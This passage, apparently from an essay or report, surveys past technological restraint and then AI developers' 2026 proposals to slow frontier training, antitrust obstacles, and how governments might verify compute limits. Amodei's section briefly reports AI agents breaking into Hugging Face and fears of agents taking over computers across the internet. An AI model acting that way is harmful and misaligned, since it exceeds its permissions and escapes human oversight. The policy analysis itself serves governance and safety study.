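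The punishment was more effective than the warning system. Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China then made implanting edited embryos a crime. Since then, no other scientist has publicly confirmed creating a gene-edited child. But commercial interest is growing. The American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million in 2025 to study whether editing embryos can be safe, and a safe method would put much more pressure on this limit.

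### Risky virus research

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic, but other scientists feared that the altered virus might start one. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for a year from January 2012.

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous. This stopped 21 projects, though NIH later let ten of them resume. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and introduced a review of each risky project. Both flu teams had permission to continue by 2019. Like President Bush's limit on stem-cell research, the pause applied only to federal money. Researchers with private or foreign funding could carry on, and the government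 was unlikely to notice unless they published. Few companies stood to earn much from the experiments, so there was little private money to replace the grants.

The Covid-19 pandemic made the question far more heated, because some people suspect that the virus came from a laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the order suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

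In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced the temporary halt with a permanent ban on federal funding for seven kinds of experiment when they could seriously harm society. The seven include making a microbe spread more easily, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. Earlier rules applied to listed microbes, but the new rules apply to any microbe, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Borderline projects go to an independent panel. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the planned start.

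The government relies on scientists to declare whether their own work is dangerous. The panel may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that work is not dangerous, and a scientist who fails to report banned work can lose federal funding for up to five years. If the auditors checked a quarter at random and always recognised a false declaration, a scientist who made one false declaration a year would have a 24 percent chance of going undetected for five years. Universities that take federal money must also report risky work that others pay for. Companies that take no federal money face no ban, although the government is considering further legislation.

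Scientists disagree about how strict the limits on dangerous gain-of-function (GOF) research should be. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the ban on experiments like those with bird flu and praised the separate review of borderline cases. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could turn out too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should spend more on safe laboratories instead of risking a ban on research that detects and treats disease.

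Their dispute shows a weakness in fine-grained relinquishment, which costs little only if people can say in advance which experiments are dangerous. A vague rule may stop harmless work, as the tuberculosis researchers fear, and still let a determined scientist argue that a dangerous project falls outside it.

### Mirror-image bacteria

A more recent limit concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet build. Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. For example, its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in its DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each molecule. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so it could cause fatal infections and spread largely unchecked.

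In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Several of them had seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds after studying the risks in a 299-page technical report, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The scientists estimated that the ability to make a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would require large investments.

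They did not ask anyone to give up mirror molecules. These break down slowly in the body and rarely provoke the immune system, so they could be useful as drugs, and chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. Mirror bacteria might make them more cheaply, but that gain is small. Kurzweil accepted a very similar line in 2000 for self-replicating machines.

Support for the limit grew during 2025 and 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, which could lead to regulation. A UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two American funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund work aimed at mirror organisms, according to ECOticias. The American funding ban of July 2026 also covers mirror organisms, though only in a footnote.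 That same month, RAND researchers published a strategy for preventing the creation of mirror organisms "by anyone, anywhere". Scientists and regulators discussed the subject again in Singapore in September.

No government has passed a law against mirror life, according to 虎嗅网, and scientists disagree about whether one is needed. The danger is uncertain because nobody has a mirror organism to study. British government advisers have pointed out that mirror-image molecules might help a bacterium hide from the immune system but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

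It is also unclear who might continue. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. However, Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary of the RAND work, reports that some laboratories have said they aim to build a living mirror cell. Both could be true if those laboratories have since dropped that aim, but outsiders would find this hard to check. RAND's researchers expect few reliable warning signs. They also think a government might pursue mirror life if it believed it could control it as a weapon, and they want the United States to work openly with China to prevent this.

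The secret Soviet programme is a reason to take that possibility seriously, although a weapon that could spread everywhere would also threaten its owner. In most of the earlier cases, people tightened the rules after something had gone wrong, such as the ozone hole, Iraq's hidden nuclear programme or He's gene-edited twins, and they still had time to respond. If the scientists are right about mirror bacteria, the first failure could be irreversible.

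This limit has had almost no economic cost so far, because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium anyway. It will be tested if the work gets easier. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built several of its basic parts, according to BBC Science Focus.

### Were these technologies worth much?

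In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), AI researcher Katja Grace argues that people often slow valuable technologies out of caution. She lists about ten kinds of technology that she guesses have substantial economic value but that people have pursued much more slowly than they could have. They include nuclear power, genetically modified crops, human cloning, new recreational drugs and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). One of her medical examples is vaccines against strep A bacteria. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacteria were killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

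Grace also points out that a technology can arrive late even when nobody tries to slow it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to develop a drug from it until 1939. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think. Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 possible examples of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, though he says many need much more investigation.

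Lists of past cases of restraint may include technologies that failed because they were not worth much, since their supporters or critics may later credit the failure to public opinion. Early electric cars, for instance, had poor batteries when they lost to petrol cars. Historians may also overlook real cases of restraint, because a technology that nobody built leaves few records.

AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, examined three cases more closely in *Incentivized technologies not pursued* and estimated the value of each technology. It estimated that geoengineering would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. It put the value of challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine faster, at a similar amount for the Covid-19 pandemic. It valued nuclear power at $1 billion to $10 billion a year for the countries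 that restricted it.

These are benefits to society, but a company or government acts mainly on the share it can keep. Getting a vaccine approved a month earlier might have saved thousands of lives without earning Pfizer much more money. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt its cases, because the incentive to pursue the technology might have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion.

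Of the three cases, geoengineering is the hardest to explain by anything other than restraint. AI Impacts estimates that it would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the benefit. A country that received 1 percent of the benefit could pay the whole cost and get back ten times what it spent. But the estimates are uncertain, and a country can wait until warming does more damage, because the method would work within months or years. Scientific disapproval has also weakened. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold in two years.

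Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, makes the strongest version of the objection in *The future of AI is already written*. It argues that countries can easily restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and dams also generate electricity. It considers technologies without substitutes the real test, and cites nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them. The company has an interest in persuading people that automation is inevitable, but its point about substitutes fits most of the cases here.

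In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that Mechanize's claim cannot be disproved. If people build a technology, Mechanize can call it decisive, and if they don't, it can say the technology never mattered enough. One way to avoid this problem is to judge a technology's value by what people believed beforehand. By that standard, nuclear weapons are evidence for both sides. Governments considered them extremely valuable, and nine countries have them, but many others that could have built them did not.

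*Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review, finds little precedent for regulating a technology that could raise output tenfold, because few technologies ever have. Its closest comparison is the Industrial Revolution, when England failed to keep its machines from spreading abroad. But England was trying to keep an advantage and went on using the machines itself. Its failure shows how hard it is to deny a valuable technology to others who want it, but not whether countries could agree to hold back together.

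### Conditions that recur

The table compares the limits. The dates are when each took effect or when scientists first called for it.

| Limit | Value to those who held back | Who could have continued | How others could notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA work, 1974–75 | Large, but only delayed | Many laboratories | Publications, colleagues | Held until rules replaced it |
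| Biological weapons, 1975 | Low | Many states | No inspections | Huge Soviet breach; most states complied |
| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1970 | High | Dozens of states | Inspections, tests, scarce materials | Nine states have them |
| CFCs, 1989 | Moderate, with substitutes | Chemical companies | Air samples | About 99% gone; one large breach |
| Human cloning, 1997 | Low | Specialised laboratories | Births, publicity | No confirmed case |
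| Heritable gene editing, 2015 | Low so far | Many laboratories | Mostly publicity | Three known children |
| US funding of some virus research, 2014–17 | Mostly scientific | Privately or foreign-funded laboratories | Grants, publications | Held until review replaced it |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Low | Nobody yet | Few warning signs | Too early to judge |

Restraint usually lasted where people gave up little or had something else to use. But low value alone did not guarantee restraint. Biological weapons were worth much less than nuclear ones, yet the ban on them was secretly violated on a larger scale. The most likely reason is that a nuclear programme needs rare materials and large plants that inspectors and satellites can find, while a biological weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine factory. The United States and the Soviet Union also had a shared reason to enforce the nuclear treaty,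 because both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

It also helped when someone could punish a breach or withhold something valuable. NIH could take away grants, members of the Montreal Protocol refused to trade CFCs with countries outside it, and China imprisoned He Jiankui. AI Impacts similarly concludes from its own cases that social disapproval works best alongside enforceable rules. It adds that scientists have the most influence early, before many people have built careers on a technology. The pause on recombinant DNA and the warning about mirror bacteria fit this pattern, but CFCs are an exception, because governments ended a decades-old industry.

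Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions. Value, visibility, punishment and timing can combine in sixteen ways even if each is either present or absent, and one of the eight cases has hardly begun. The six cases in biology are also not fully independent, because the same scientists and funders often took part and later groups deliberately copied Asilomar. All eight are among the best-known examples of restraint, so they may not be typical.

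None of the cases in which restraint held required firms to give up their main source of income. DuPont could stop making CFCs because it earned 98 percent of its revenue from other products. Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their revenue from AI models, and neither has another business that could replace that income.

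## Can competing firms agree to slow down?

By the end of 2026, the leaders of four large American AI developers had said publicly that the industry should slow down, but had not announced any agreement on how much to slow or what would happen to a firm that broke its word. American antitrust law, which protects competition between firms, may forbid such an agreement, and one capable developer could undo it by staying out. So far the firms have mostly made promises about their own conduct and asked the government to set rules for everyone.

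### Promises by a single firm

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous models. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

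A policy that requires a firm to pause only when it is well ahead of all its rivals may be sensible for one firm, but it cannot slow an industry. Only one developer can have such a lead at any time, so if every developer adopted the policy, at most one would have to pause, and in a close race none would. Anthropic can still choose to pause without a lead, and it delayed a training run in November although its rivals were close.

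In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a statement about the pressure on each firm not to slow down alone, and asked governments to pace frontier development. The employees knew this pressure firsthand but could not commit their employers to anything. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found empirical evidence for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research.

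On 6 September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that he expected AI developers to slow down voluntarily for safety reasons, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a way for firms to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI was beginning to speed up its own development, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had shown how badly a group of them could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the entire internet.

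Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He believed that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside the company with access like an employee's.
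2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Amodei wrote that some of the most useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that he suggested limits on training compute, on the structure of training runs and on the use of AI to improve AI.

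Three rivals replied the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Newspapers reported a rare consensus, but the replies committed their companies to very little.

| Developer | What its leader said | What the company promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei proposed all three steps | Embedded evaluators, whatever rivals did |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators too |
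| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| Google | Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work | Nothing specific |

None of the four promised to train more slowly, but Altman said that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" and that safety work was worth the cost. He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to address safety (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves.

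Both companies later held back some work, possibly losing sales, so they partly met Sacks's challenge. Google kept releasing models. It released four in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's plans. Google had probably trained at least some of them before September, so the releases show little about how fast it was training new models, but they do show that a company could give its endorsement and keep releasing models.

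### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company was to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

The accord covers more firms than the September promises did, since Google, SpaceXAI and Meta signed it. But it is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor might expose a reckless company, but controls, auditors and committees do not by themselves limit how fast a company may train.

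Amodei welcomed the accord but thought it was not enough. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that even one company can endanger the public by abandoning its voluntary commitments.

### The proposals of 30 November

When Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay on 30 November, he also outlined a federal law. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block dangerous ones. Every frontier developer would have to let evaluators work inside the company.

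The other two parts of the law would limit speed directly. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors, and an agency could extend the wait. The law would also either cap the compute that companies use to make models more capable, or ban models above set levels of ability unless their safeguards had improved to match. UA.News reports that Amodei prefers the ban, with an agency choosing the levels.

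Anthropic adopted a weaker version of the waiting period for itself. It waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work. A firm that waited 90 days while its rivals did not could lose most of a few months' lead, so the shorter wait limits what Anthropic risks by going first.

Amodei still opposed a pause in AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued, as Kurzweil had in 2023, that rivals would get ahead and that people would lose great benefits. He added that he believes AI can be built safely. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence with Senator Bernie Sanders, replied that slowing down was not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

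OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had already called for common international standards in September. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a more ambitious proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Developers could raise the limits as they gained confidence in their safety methods, but they would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each level. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

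A limit on AI models' ability requires a way to measure that ability, and OpenAI suggests combining perplexity with other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

Developers' perplexity figures are hard to compare, partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 150. If the first has a perplexity of 10, the second has a perplexity of 10^(100/150), or about 4.6, and wrongly appears much better. Developers could correct for this by measuring perplexity per character. But Pachocki also concedes that perplexity misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας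 για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more capable.

Altman and Brockman said OpenAI wants shared limits because it had paused the training of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals kept to similar standards. They did not say who would enforce the limits.

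### Why a pact could be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight's lawyers warn that a court could treat a pact to slow AI development as a limit on output. If it did, the companies probably could not defend themselves by proving that the pact made AI safer.

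In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the law assumes competition is good for customers and does not let competitors decide otherwise.

The legal risk of a pact could depend heavily on its wording. A promise by competitors to develop AI more slowly carries the most risk. They would face less if they funded safety research together while each set its own timetable, according to Holland & Knight. A shared safety test might fall between the two, since courts often judge industry standards by the rule of reason. But a test so strict that no firm could pass it for a year would look much like an agreement to stop.

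Each company can legally slow down on its own, even if it hopes that others will follow. It can also join its competitors in asking Congress for a law that restricts them all. But it takes a legal risk if it tells a rival, "We will slow down if you do." Two rivals need that kind of conditional promise when each would hold back only if it trusted the other to do the same.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, passed in 1984 and later extended, mainly protects companies that do research together. Courts must judge a joint research venture by the rule of reason, and if the companies notify the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of the usual three times that amount. The Act generally excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research, except where the restriction is needed to protect shared secrets. A joint laboratory for AI safety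 could therefore qualify, but a promise by its members to train fewer models elsewhere probably could not. Holland & Knight concludes that existing law gives only partial protection.

### The class action of September 2026

Four paying users filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They claim that the four companies illegally agreed to slow AI development.

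The plaintiffs claim that their subscriptions are worth less. Subscribers pay partly for the better models that will arrive during the year, so if competitors agree to delay those models, subscribers get less for the same price. Suppose a slowdown reduced the value of a subscription by $2 a month for each of 10 million users. After a year the damage would be $240 million, which the court would triple to $720 million. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

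To win, the plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies made an agreement, not just that they said similar things. The public replies to Amodei are weak evidence of an agreement, since Musk and Hassabis did not promise anything specific. The plaintiffs also allege that the coordination began months earlier (Eastman, 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*). Private messages or meetings from that period could make their case much stronger. They would then have to estimate how good the models would have been without a slowdown, which is hard because safety incidents gave OpenAI its own reasons to stop training.

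SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take its part to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November, the judge had refused to separate it (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling did not settle whether the companies had agreed to anything.

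Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI face a suit for slowing down. On 12 November, four non-profits filed another suit in a California state court to stop the same five companies from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If the non-profits won, the order would hold back all five companies without any agreement between them.

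### The dispute over an exemption

In a footnote to his September essay, Amodei suggested that the government could mediate between developers or waive antitrust restrictions. A waiver would need to come from Congress to be safe. The Department of Justice can tell companies that it does not intend to sue over a plan, but customers could still sue.

In emergencies, the Defense Production Act already lets the US government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under those agreements. The government used this in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Those companies were trying to get more to customers, whereas an agreement between AI developers to slow down would delay some of what customers get.

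Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI developer Cohere, opposes a waiver. He told Amodei that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules for such an important technology. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026) went further in the *Washington Monthly*, where *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* called the request for an exemption "a ruse". Altman's reply weakens the case for a broad waiver, because a company can admit evaluators, delay a release and publish its test results without one. Companies need legal protection mainly to set a common pace.

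### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Competitors can profit from slowing down together even if the technology endangers nobody. Suppose two firms each earn 100 a year and spend 40 of it on research, mostly to keep up with each other. If both cut their research to 20, neither gains on the other and each makes 20 more, while their customers wait longer for better products. A firm that sincerely feared a disaster would make the same extra profit, so we can't infer its motive from the profit alone.

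If Anthropic cut the compute it uses for training, research and its own work by a fifth from its early 2026 level, it would free about $1.2 billion worth of compute every six months. Not all of this would be a cash saving, because it has fixed computing contracts.

A joint slowdown can also keep the leading firms ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern might be genuine but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares when he called for everyone to slow down. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself.

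Rules can also favour large companies, because a small company has to cover the same legal and auditing costs from less revenue. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its early 2026 rate, but a quarter of the revenue of a company earning $200 million. This matters less if the rules apply only to frontier models. A company that can spend billions on training can afford $50 million for compliance, and a smaller company would not have to comply.

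In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which gave the company's critics a new argument. Part of the dispute was about whether federal rules would override state ones. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed a federal law that would override state laws on the safety matters it covered. After the leak, one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise the draft, and by 30 November Amodei wanted states to be free to set stricter rules in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had obeyed the new law. A company that wanted only protection would probably not ask for either provision.

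The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture. According to UA.News, he argues that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, while this debate is public and the public distrusts the industry. The leaked bill partly supports him, since Anthropic changed its position after people could read the draft, but it also shows that the company had first promoted a version more favourable to itself. A proposal can both reduce a real danger and help the firms that wrote it, so its details matter more than their motives. A limit that ends when a developer passes an independent safety test is easier to defend than one that lasts until the companies decide to lift it.

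### One developer outside the pact

Suppose the members of a pact slow down to a fraction *s* of their former speed, while an outsider that is *L* months behind continues at full speed. The outsider gains 1 − *s* months of progress on them every month, so it catches up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months.

| Speed of the members | Outsider 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
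| Full pause | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half speed | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 80% of full speed | 15 months | 30 months | 60 months |

Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that leading American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Google were three months behind and stayed out of an American pact to develop at half speed, it would take the lead after about six months. The members would then have to speed up again or accept a permanent loss of customers. A milder slowdown could last much longer, but it would add less time for safety research.

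A firm outside the agreement might slow down too, since it would have less to copy from the leaders. But it could hire researchers who disliked the slowdown and sell to customers who wanted the newest model.

An outsider can also defeat the purpose of a pact without taking anyone's customers. If four companies are careful but a fifth releases a model that helps people attack computer networks, the attacks still happen. Amodei accepts a limit on how much to slow down for a similar reason. He wrote that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese projects, those projects will pull ahead and endanger national security.

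### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could make promises easier to believe. Amodei compares them to the officials whom regulators sometimes place inside large banks. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, and would report incidents and check whether the company followed its own safety rules. If a developer quietly resumed a training run, its rivals might learn of it in days instead of waiting for the finished model.

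Independent evaluators could also reduce the legal risk. Competitors that showed one another their training plans would create evidence for an antitrust case. An independent group could instead inspect each company separately and report only whether it had kept its promise. Amodei suggested METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as one evaluator.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not giving them the full access they promised because they want to protect their trade secrets. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, told Huamani and Chan that such audits will remain voluntary and under the companies' control until companies settle and publish their commitments. A company could end the arrangement when an evaluator's findings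 started to cost it money. An evaluator who finds that a company is training too fast can report it but has no power to stop it.

### What a law would change

A law would solve several of these problems. Companies that obey a legal limit are not conspiring with one another, so they would not need an antitrust waiver. The limit would also apply to developers that had refused to join a pact and to any new company that reached the frontier.

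An agreement to slow down would need penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. If a company could make $10 billion by secretly racing ahead and had a 50 percent chance of being caught, it would still expect to profit if the fine was less than $20 billion. Letting an agency block a model, as Amodei proposes, could work better than a fine, because a company gains much less from training a model it cannot use or sell.

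Enforcement would depend on a competent agency. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but worries that companies could satisfy the law with reports that reveal little. Governments face both problems in other industries and still regulate banks and aircraft.

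Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that such a law might have a better chance from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. But Trump, who could veto it, has warned that strict rules would slow American progress. Congress also cannot order the leading Chinese developers to slow down.

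## Could governments verify and enforce a worldwide limit?

Governments could not reliably verify a worldwide limit on AI training today, but with serious effort they could probably do so in about five years. This is the conclusion of *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The United States and China, whose companies train nearly all the leading models, have so far agreed only to hold talks.

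A frontier training run is easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory, because it needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, since the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers.

### When does cheating pay?

To enforce a limit, governments need a rule they can measure, a fair chance of detecting a breach before it pays off, and a penalty larger than the gain. If cheating is worth *G*, the chance of detection is *p* and the penalty is *F*, a government that cares only about its own payoff will obey when

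*p* × *F* > *G*

As with fines for AI companies, if a cheater would gain 10 and has an even chance of being caught, the penalty must be above 20 to deter it. This assumes that the cheater keeps the gain even when caught. If inspectors catch the breach early enough to stop it, the cheater gets the 10 only when nobody notices, so a smaller penalty is enough.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the cheater keeps the gain | Penalty needed if detection stops the breach |
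|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 40 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 2.5 |

Late detection can also weaken the penalty. Suppose other countries could impose a penalty of 30 on a government that has just begun an illegal training run. If the run gives that government much better cyber weapons or a far stronger economy, other countries might later be able to impose only 5. Even the certainty of being caught at that point would not deter a government that expected to gain 10 from the run.

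Inspectors have to detect an illegal run before it finishes. If they have a 10 percent chance of detecting one each month, they have only a 27 percent chance of catching a run that takes three months. To have an even chance of catching it, they would need a monthly chance of about 21 percent.

False alarms are a further problem when penalties are severe. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 data centres a year, one of which is breaking the rules. Their test detects a real breach 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags an honest site 1 percent of the time. It would produce about ten false alarms, so only about one flagged site in twelve would be guilty. Governments would need a second check before imposing sanctions, and the cheater could keep training in the meantime.

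### Limits on training compute

Most draft treaties limit training compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single calculation with decimal numbers. A developer can estimate the total for a training run from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. A treaty could instead limit what models can do, but governments would then have to agree on how to measure ability.

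The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require any run between 10^22 and 10^24 to be approved and monitored by its officials. Smaller runs would need no permission, and people could keep using the models they already had.

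The upper limit is about a twentieth of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues set it this low because nobody knows how large a training run would be dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

This limit would apply to far more organisations than the eight frontier developers. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision calculations a second. At half that speed, a run of 10^24 calculations takes about 280,000 chip-hours. At a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the run costs about $700,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford.

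*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a less drastic approach, which would allow training above a threshold, but only under strict oversight. A network of government AI safety institutes would supervise audits of the model, the developer's security and its management. Countries might accept this more readily than a ban, but the auditors would have to decide whether a model is safe, which is much harder than adding up its training compute.

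### Counting and locating chips

Governments can enforce a compute limit only if they know where the chips are. Tracking new chips is relatively easy because few companies make them. Each chip could have a unique number, and its owner would have to report every sale or move. Scher and colleagues propose that police and intelligence agencies look for chips already sold, using sales records, electricity consumption, tips from employees and inspections at short notice.

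Response times can also help to prove where a chip is. If a computer at a known location signals a chip and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Nvidia has developed optional software that estimates location from these delays. The software does not show whether the chip is training a model.

The count would have to be very accurate. If inspectors accounted for 99 percent of a million H100s, the missing 10,000 could reach MIRI's upper limit in little more than a day and match the compute used to train GPT-4 in just over three weeks.

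MIRI's draft would therefore require owners to keep any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half speed, they would take about two years to reach the upper limit but only a week to reach the lower one. The rule would not cover a gaming computer, but many companies and universities would have to move their machines or rent space in a monitored data centre.

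### Inspecting data centres

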